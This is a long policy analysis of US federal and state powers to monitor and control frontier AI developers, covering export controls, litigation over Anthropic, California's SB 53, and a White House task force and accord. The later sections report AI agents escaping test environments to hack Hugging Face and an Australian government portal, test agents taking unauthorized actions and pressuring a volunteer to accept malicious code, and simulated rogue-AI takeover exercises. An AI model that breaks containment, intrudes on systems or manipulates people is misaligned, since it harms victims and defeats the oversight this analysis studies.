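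### The reporting rule of 2023

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president study whether American industry could meet the needs of national defense. Officials can demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress has to renew the power periodically.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to make developers report to the Commerce Department. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It would take 20,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, about 58 days to reach the higher threshold. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when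 nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do.

Developers had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version of these reporting requirements, which would have companies report every quarter on large training runs planned for the next six months. Commerce had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

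This was the closest the federal government has come to routinely getting information about models before their release. But Commerce received only written answers, which it couldn't use to stop a training run. Critics doubted that a law about industrial capacity could support permanent monitoring of AI, and no court ever decided the question. The revocation left the statute in place, so a future president could try again.

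Another part of the same act lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon might use the act to obtain its models without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth didn't try this, and it is unclear whether the power to prioritize government orders also lets the government change a product's terms of use.

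### When is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States who is not a permanent resident counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

BIS normally makes rules in public, but it can send one company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. One such letter took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

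It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The legality of the letter depends on what exactly Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

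- The weights are the easiest to control, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.
- A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to build or use something already on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would support limits on dangerous answers. To support a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.
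- Remote use of the model is the weakest candidate, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the objection to treating remote use as an export. A user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to millions of questions. But with enough work, engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs.

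Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the letter but dropped the case once Commerce lifted the controls. Commerce therefore got the shutdown it wanted without a court ruling on its legal theory.

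The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications but have no formal say over these letters. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", in effect using its export power as a threat to get developers to take part in a voluntary framework.

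Export law is a clumsy threat because it can cut off a developer's foreign customers but not an American hacker. A developer that checked its users' passports could keep serving Americans. A letter from Commerce also doesn't require the company to explain how its model works, although the department can ask questions when the company applies for a license.

### Emergencies, secrets and consumers

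The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review judged this law an even weaker legal basis than export law in the Anthropic case. Congress has protected "informational materials" from such controls, and a model's answers may count as such materials. The existing emergency order on communications technology was also meant for imports from hostile countries, whereas Anthropic was selling an American product to foreigners.

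Whether secrecy laws apply to an AI developer depends largely on the developer's own choices. If an inventor applies for a patent and a defense agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. AI companies tend to protect their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, so those methods never go through this review. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A company's private research therefore can't be classified unless the company takes on classified work or the research concerns nuclear weapons, which a separate law covers.

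The FTC has the widest power to ask questions. It can order companies to answer written questions about their business and practices, even when it suspects no wrongdoing. In 2023 it began investigating OpenAI over possible harm to consumers, including harm from false statements about people. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships, and in September 2025 it questioned seven companies about chatbots that act as companions.

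The FTC could probably ask a company about a model it used only in-house, but it would need a reason connected to consumers or competition, and it has no laboratory for testing cyberweapons. It can also sue companies for deceiving customers, so it might have a case against a developer that published a safety policy and secretly ignored it. A developer could reduce its risk of being sued by promising less in the policy.

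### Two courts, two answers on Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time an American company had received that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, a military procurement law, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has similar wording but refers to "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the use of each statute in a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

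On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Pentagon had argued that the company might disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it or see what soldiers asked it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

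Lin also found it strange that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. In any case, the military procurement law only allowed Hegseth to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, so he could not bar defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as he had announced on social media. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from someone else.

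A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the 2018 law on September 25, by two votes to one. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the case turned on two verbs. Supply-chain risk under that law includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it, so that a supplier needs no hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.)

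Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about the definition of a supply-chain risk. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since the appeals court also found no constitutional violation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would. Until then, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law.

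In the Pentagon's defense, Thayer (2026) reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but the designation is a poor way to manage the dangers of AI. It gives the government no information about a model and no leverage over a developer that doesn't want government business. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that keeps the right to refuse dangerous uses may also count as the risk, which gives developers a reason to give up safeguards.

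### What California and New York collect

Only state laws require developers to report regularly on the dangers of frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as Biden's rule. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

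SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state learns less from these reports than it could, because the companies assess themselves and send it a summary without giving it access to the model. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked another organization might not have met either definition.

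New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers.

Federal agencies don't automatically see what the states collect. California may share incident reports with the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security, but it doesn't have to. CAISI has no right to read the files of California's Office of Emergency Services, which holds the reports.

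The federal government has been trying to override these laws. In December 2025 Trump directed agencies to challenge state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, Chamberlain Hrdlicka reports. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress had passed no general AI law by late August, according to Gold. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting rule, the federal government could no longer even ask California for copies of developers' reports.

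### Models that never leave the company

Suppose again that a developer keeps a powerful model in-house. It has sold nothing to the public, applied for no patents and signed no Pentagon contract, so most of the powers in the table don't apply. Commerce could restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, but only if it knew the model existed. Commerce could probably send the company a Defense Production Act survey, but it has had no standing survey program for AI developers since January 2025. California might get a summary up to three months later.

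CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes frontier AI development as relatively opaque to the government, with critical information held inside private companies. Part of the problem is a missing power to demand documents, but agencies also have no legal duty to ask for information. Under most of the existing laws, officials can choose whether to act after an event such as a sale, an export or a complaint. Neither these laws nor the voluntary June framework requires a federal agency to look at the most advanced internal models every month.

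The government can still get information by pressuring companies, as Anthropic's promise to cooperate after Commerce's letter suggests. But officials need to know roughly what they are looking for before they can threaten anyone over it. A company that found its internal model hard to control might also be less willing to say so if the likely response were an overnight shutdown.

CSET proposes a law that would require developers to publish how they intend their models to behave and how they manage risks. Developers would report more sensitive matters, such as dangerous new abilities, to a government body such as CAISI or BIS. Employees would get a secure way to report danger, and the law would protect those who used it. Ordinary whistleblower laws may not cover them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and running a dangerous model inside a company may not be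 illegal.

### Objections to wider powers

Civil-liberties groups can point to the Anthropic case as a warning. Organizations as different as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute backed the company in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). If a cabinet secretary could use a procurement law to punish a company for its opinions, an agency with permanent access to every laboratory would have many more ways to do it. Representative Gregory Meeks made a related complaint that Commerce was setting major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

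The Constitution also limits what Congress could order. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a business must usually have a chance to challenge an inspection before a neutral judge, with exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated controversial content, because it probably compelled speech unconstitutionally. A requirement to report confidentially on whether a model can break into computers would be easier to defend than a requirement to report publicly on the political opinions in its output, but a company could still challenge it in court.

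One objection concerns competition, since large developers may welcome rules that hurt their rivals. Just Security warns that the June order lets leading companies and the White House jointly decide which "trusted partners" get the best models first, perhaps permanently. Inspectors could also leak trade secrets or later take jobs with a competitor. Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may hesitate to show a model to an American spy agency.

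These objections are strongest against secret criteria and case-by-case approval. They are weaker against a reporting duty that exempts small companies through a public threshold, limits how officials may use the answers, and gives companies a right of appeal. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a government power to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei's proposal, published days before the Commerce letter arrived, would base that power on outside assessments and include protection against political favoritism.

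## Can a White House coordinator replace an accountable agency?

Amodei's proposal would need an act of Congress. A president who doesn't want to wait for one can appoint a coordinator, often called a "czar", to get agencies to use the powers they already have. A coordinator's influence comes from the president. Coordinators can call officials from several departments to a meeting and take any unresolved dispute to the president. Most White House staff don't need Senate confirmation, so a coordinator can start within days.

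A typical coordinator has no statute to rely on, little money, and a small staff, some of them on loan from agencies. Congress also has trouble questioning coordinators. Presidents of both parties have claimed that nobody can force their close advisers to testify, although some federal judges have rejected the claim.

Scholars disagree about whether czars are too strong or too weak. In *The President's Czars* (2012), the political scientists Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell object that some czars make binding decisions without Senate approval and largely out of Congress's reach. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos, in *Czars in the White House* (2015), treat czars more as a management tool for problems that span departments. Paul Light, who studies government at New York University, told the Wall Street Journal in 2008 that the czars of the previous fifty years had all been failures.

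### Ridge, Klain and the drug czars

Nine days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush announced a White House Office of Homeland Security under Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania. Ridge could review what agencies planned to spend on homeland security, but the agencies kept control of their money. When he proposed merging the border agencies, the departments that stood to lose them resisted. In 2002 senators from both parties asked him to testify about a budget request of roughly $38 billion, and the White House refused because he was a presidential adviser. That June, Bush proposed a homeland security department. Ridge became its first secretary in January 2003, this time with a statute, a budget and the Senate's approval.

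Ron Klain had an easier job as Ebola coordinator, a post President Obama gave him in October 2014 after a patient died of the disease in Dallas and two nurses caught it. Klain was a lawyer with no medical training, but he had run the offices of two vice presidents and knew how to get decisions made. Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money that December, dozens of American hospitals prepared to treat patients, and Klain left in February 2015 with no outbreak in the United States. His record is a fair counterexample to Light, though Klain may not deserve all the credit, because Ebola does not spread easily in a country with good hospitals.

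Congress tried to create a stronger coordinator in 1988, when it established the Office of National Drug Control Policy. The Senate confirms the director, who testifies to Congress and certifies whether each agency's drug budget is adequate. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget. But the director can't move the money, and the agencies still run the programs. A president with other priorities can also shrink the office, as President Clinton did in 1993 when he cut its staff from 146 to 25.

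| Coordinator | Legal basis | Did the Senate confirm them for this job? | Power over agencies' budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Ridge, 2001–2003 | Executive order | No | Review and advice |
| Ron Klain, 2014–2015 | President's appointment | No | None |
| Drug policy director, since 1989 | Act of Congress | Yes | Can refuse to certify drug budgets |
| David Sacks (AI), 2025–2026 | President's appointment, part-time | No | None |
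| Jay Clayton (AI), since October 2026 | President's announcement and a charter | No, only as intelligence director | None known for AI; shapes the intelligence budget |

Klain also coordinated agencies that already had the power to act. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could quarantine travelers, and the Pentagon could send troops to build clinics in West Africa. A coordinator for frontier AI has much less to work with, because agencies can stop a release only by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The coordinator could get agencies to use their existing powers sooner, but couldn't give them new ones.

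### Influence without an office

President Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, helped produce the 2024 memorandum. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, chaired a White House AI Council that brought the departments together. They got agencies to accept dozens of assignments with deadlines. But both left with Biden in January 2025, and Trump's revocation of the 2023 order ended the council, so nobody who had negotiated the assignments was still in the White House when most fell due.

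Trump had already chosen the venture capitalist David Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar". Sacks was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who expect to work no more than 130 days in any 365. That status let him stay at his investment firm, and he received ethics waivers for some of the holdings he had kept. He helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and gave up the post in March 2026.

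Leaving the role of AI czar made surprisingly little difference to Sacks's influence. He had already helped stop the May signing with a phone call when, in the week before Trump signed the June order, he wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. At the end of September, Basu (2026) still called him Trump's AI adviser in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Four days later, Ruberry (2026) called him the "former AI czar" in *Trump unveils AI task force* and listed him as a member of the task force.

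When an agency head leaves, the legal powers pass to a successor. Sacks's influence rested on Trump's trust, so he kept it after he left, when he no longer had a job that Congress could ask about. Sollenberger and Rozell's worry about unaccountable power therefore applies to him, even though he never had the authority to make binding decisions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force coordinates the federal effort on AI and reports to Trump and Susie Wiles. Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defense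 and Treasury secretaries are also members.

None of the task force's four leaders works at Commerce, which employs the model testers and holds the export powers used against Anthropic. Ferguson's presence could matter more than it seems because the FTC has the widest power to question companies, but he would be using the FTC's authority, not the task force's. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the group itself would have.

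The task force also has two aims that could conflict. Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that it would assess risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission had similar aims but, unlike the task force, could refuse a license.

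At its first official meeting, on October 15, the group adopted a charter and started a 120-day clock, which runs out on February 12, 2027. By then it has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and work out what the federal government is responsible for. It asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to study three areas, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

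- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- model control and accountability

The last item puts loss of control on the White House's agenda, which the June order did not do, though for now only as a subject for a report.

The task force also told AI companies to report incidents. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies have good reasons to comply, since Commerce showed in June how quickly it could take a product away from customers. But no federal law requires them to report such incidents to Clayton, and a company that failed to report one would not break any rule that the task force can enforce.

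### The accord and its deadlines

The task force inherited a set of promises. On September 29, five days before Trump announced the group, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. (Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, is not among them.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

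1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
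4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord goes further than the June order in one respect. The order offers the government access only shortly before a planned release, while the accord applies from training onward, so a company that followed it carefully would monitor even a model it never released.

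The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the board committee to review compliance, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

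The companies are almost entirely responsible for checking their own compliance with the accord, through their staff, an auditor they hire and a committee of their board. ABC News reported in early November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The December deadlines help a little, because a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But no deadline applies to the audit itself, which is harder to pass than an auditor is to hire. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that communication with the task force will go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that the accord sets no clear penalty for a missed deadline.

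The four layers closely resemble how American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Clayton knows that system well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. But in accounting, the law backs each layer. The outside auditor must register with an oversight board that inspects its work, executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false reports, and the commission can sue. Accountants also have detailed standards for judging whether a company's books are correct. The science of checking whether a powerful model is under control is much younger, so an auditor might approve, in good faith, controls that don't work.

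Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start". The text allows for later laws or regulations, so the accord could become a trial run for a statute. But a trial run needs someone in government to track which promises worked, and the accord gives no agency that job.

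The FTC might have a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, but probably not against one that hired a weak auditor and truthfully said so.

### The testers move toward the White House

Eight days after Trump put Clayton in charge, news broke that the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed the news to The Information, a technology news site. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

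A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, around April. If so, the two were already supposed to be involved when the White House had CAISI's May announcement deleted and when Commerce took Fable off the market soon after its reported approval. These events could suggest that informal joint management had failed and that CAISI needed clearer lines of command, which the plan does not provide. It adds two supervisors to a unit that still legally belongs to Commerce and gets its money through it, and neither is the official whom Trump had just told to coordinate everyone.

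By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, so it is unclear how much of the October plan has taken effect.

Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. CAISI had already stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would struggle to notice. Others think being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because before the Fable takedown CAISI had little influence on the people making the decision, and its testing isn't much use if nobody consults it.

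CAISI could have both access and independence if its evaluators wrote down their findings before any political official saw them, and if Congress received a copy. The White House could still overrule the evaluators on policy grounds, but it would have to do so knowing what they had found. Informal reporting makes this harder because NIST's director is still officially CAISI's acting head and the person Congress would call, even if someone else is giving the instructions.

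### Clayton's task force as an owner

Suppose that in March 2027 an outside auditor finds that one of the six companies can't reliably stop its agents from getting around their controls. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee. If the board decides to keep the agents running while engineers look for a fix, the accord doesn't clearly require anyone to tell the government.

If Clayton did find out, he could phone the chief executive and bring the right officials together that afternoon. That would improve on June, when different offices dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in different ways. To do more than persuade, he would need Lutnick to use export controls, Ferguson to open an investigation or Trump to intervene. Clayton oversees the spy agencies as director of national intelligence, but that role gives him no general authority over an American company's software.

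So the task force fails the test of legal power. It does little better on expertise, since it depends on outside advisers and on testers who may be reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its duty is to coordinate and to write a report, partly to decide what the government's duty should be, so officials don't yet have a defined duty in which they could fail.

A White House coordinator comes closest to replacing an agency when someone has to answer for a failure. Trump has put one well-known person, Clayton, in charge, and because the Senate confirmed him to run the intelligence agencies, Congress can expect to see him more often than it saw Ridge. But his confirmation hearing in July was for the intelligence job, almost three months before the task force existed. If he had to explain the March failure, he could truthfully say that the company had promised to police itself and that other people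 had the power to stop it.

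## Who would lead the response to a frontier AI emergency?

Clayton might have a few weeks to find out who had the power to act after an audit failure like the one imagined for March 2027, but officials would have only hours if a model were already breaking into hospital computer systems. The United States has detailed plans for disasters and cyberattacks, but they were written before anyone had to deal with an AI system that had escaped from its developer.

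### How the existing plans choose a leader

The National Response Framework is the federal government's general guide to responding to disasters. Local and state officials normally lead, and federal agencies help when asked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates that help, which the framework divides into fifteen functions, with a coordinating agency for each. The Energy Department handles power supplies, for example, and the health department handles medical care. Radiological accidents have their own annex, and the lead agency depends largely on who owned or licensed the material. If a commercial reactor leaks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads the technical response because it licensed the reactor and already knows how it works.

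For cyberattacks, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016. Obama's homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question that companies and citizens often asked after an attack: "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. The directive applies most fully to "significant" incidents, such as those likely to harm national security or the economy. Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* lists three lead agencies for them:

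- The FBI leads "threat response", which means investigating the attack and trying to stop the attacker.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response", which means helping the victim get its systems running again. CISA now does this work.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

The agencies work together in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but joining it gives them no new legal powers. The Cyber Response Group, a White House committee above them, coordinates policy. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* makes the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" the committee's chair. The White House abolished that post in 2018, and Congress created the National Cyber Director in 2021. The National Cyber Director looks like the natural successor, but Lawfare found it unclear whether that office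 was leading the response to Mythos and similar cyber risks.

No public federal plan appears to name a lead for an AI incident. Biden's 2024 memorandum didn't name one in its public text, and the June 2026 order deals with testing before release. If a model attacked computers, officials would probably use PPD-41, the presidential directive on cyber incidents. Clayton would then have two roles. He would support the other agencies in the cyberattack response as director of national intelligence, and coordinate them on AI as head of the Super Intelligence Force.

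PPD-41 is also poorly suited to an escaped model. The FBI's usual job is to find a hostile attacker, but a company's AI agents may attack someone against the company's wishes. There may be no criminal to find, because federal computer crime law mostly punishes intentional intrusion. Someone would still need to check that the company had stopped its agents and knew why they escaped, and PPD-41 doesn't assign that job to any agency.

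### What happened in RAND's exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. In the "Day After AGI" exercises, players usually act as the Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn how it has developed, and discuss it again. An exercise takes two hours and needs at least ten players.

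*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials, seven of them at the level of principals, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session had no principals and only one other official, so the results partly reflect what analysts think officials would do.

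The scenario opens with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as near Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they would want China's help in locking down networks quickly. Doing both seemed impossible, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that the attacker might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and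 vehicles.

They often didn't know how to carry out even these steps. All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they relied on Homeland Security's list of critical sectors instead. They also wanted to analyze the rogue model quickly, but were unsure whether a government team or the AI companies should do it. In two sessions, players disagreed about whether ordinary people should help, perhaps by destroying infected machines. All the groups wanted to fight back against the AI, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

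Players said that the United States needed a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, but had not yet thought one through or built the capabilities for it. Their view is good evidence of what experienced people would want in a crisis. But the exercise probably makes one part of the problem look too easy, because it starts with the president's advisers already in a room, with a briefing on the attack. In a real emergency, someone would first have to recognize the danger and call the meeting.

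A companion report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six sessions about a slower crisis. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players wanted officials to be able to check such claims quickly. They disagreed about what to do next, because some mainly feared falling behind China while others were willing to give up some of America's lead for an agreement that made everyone safer. Naming a lead agency wouldn't settle that disagreement, which only the president could resolve.

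### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was a real test of who would take charge. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the models began breaking out around July 9, while taking a test of hacking skills. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers and attacked its systems from July 11 to 13, when Hugging Face stopped them. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19.

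Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had also reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced its role publicly on July 21.

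The two companies led the response. OpenAI (2026) described working with Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but described no government role. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was "monitoring" the incident by July 23. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. It may have been investigating quietly, but no agency publicly took charge.

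Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but leading commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI later gave the company access to its models with fewer restrictions. A government office with the right contacts might have arranged that access on the first day.

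In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It is unclear which government bodies, if any, Anthropic and Meta told before they went public, or whether any agency led a response.

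Covino and colleagues doubt that any federal or state law required OpenAI to report the attack. They want Congress to ask AI companies how often their agents crossed an authorized boundary in the past year, and how many of those cases the companies disclosed to a government, a victim or the public.

Government testers can lose control of agents too. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Nextgov. One agent created fake identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. If CAISI had a similar accident, the U.S. government's main civilian experts on frontier models would be investigating themselves.

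### Three months to reach the prime minister

In Australia, a warning went astray even though the government has specialist offices for cyber and AI emergencies. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance program. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

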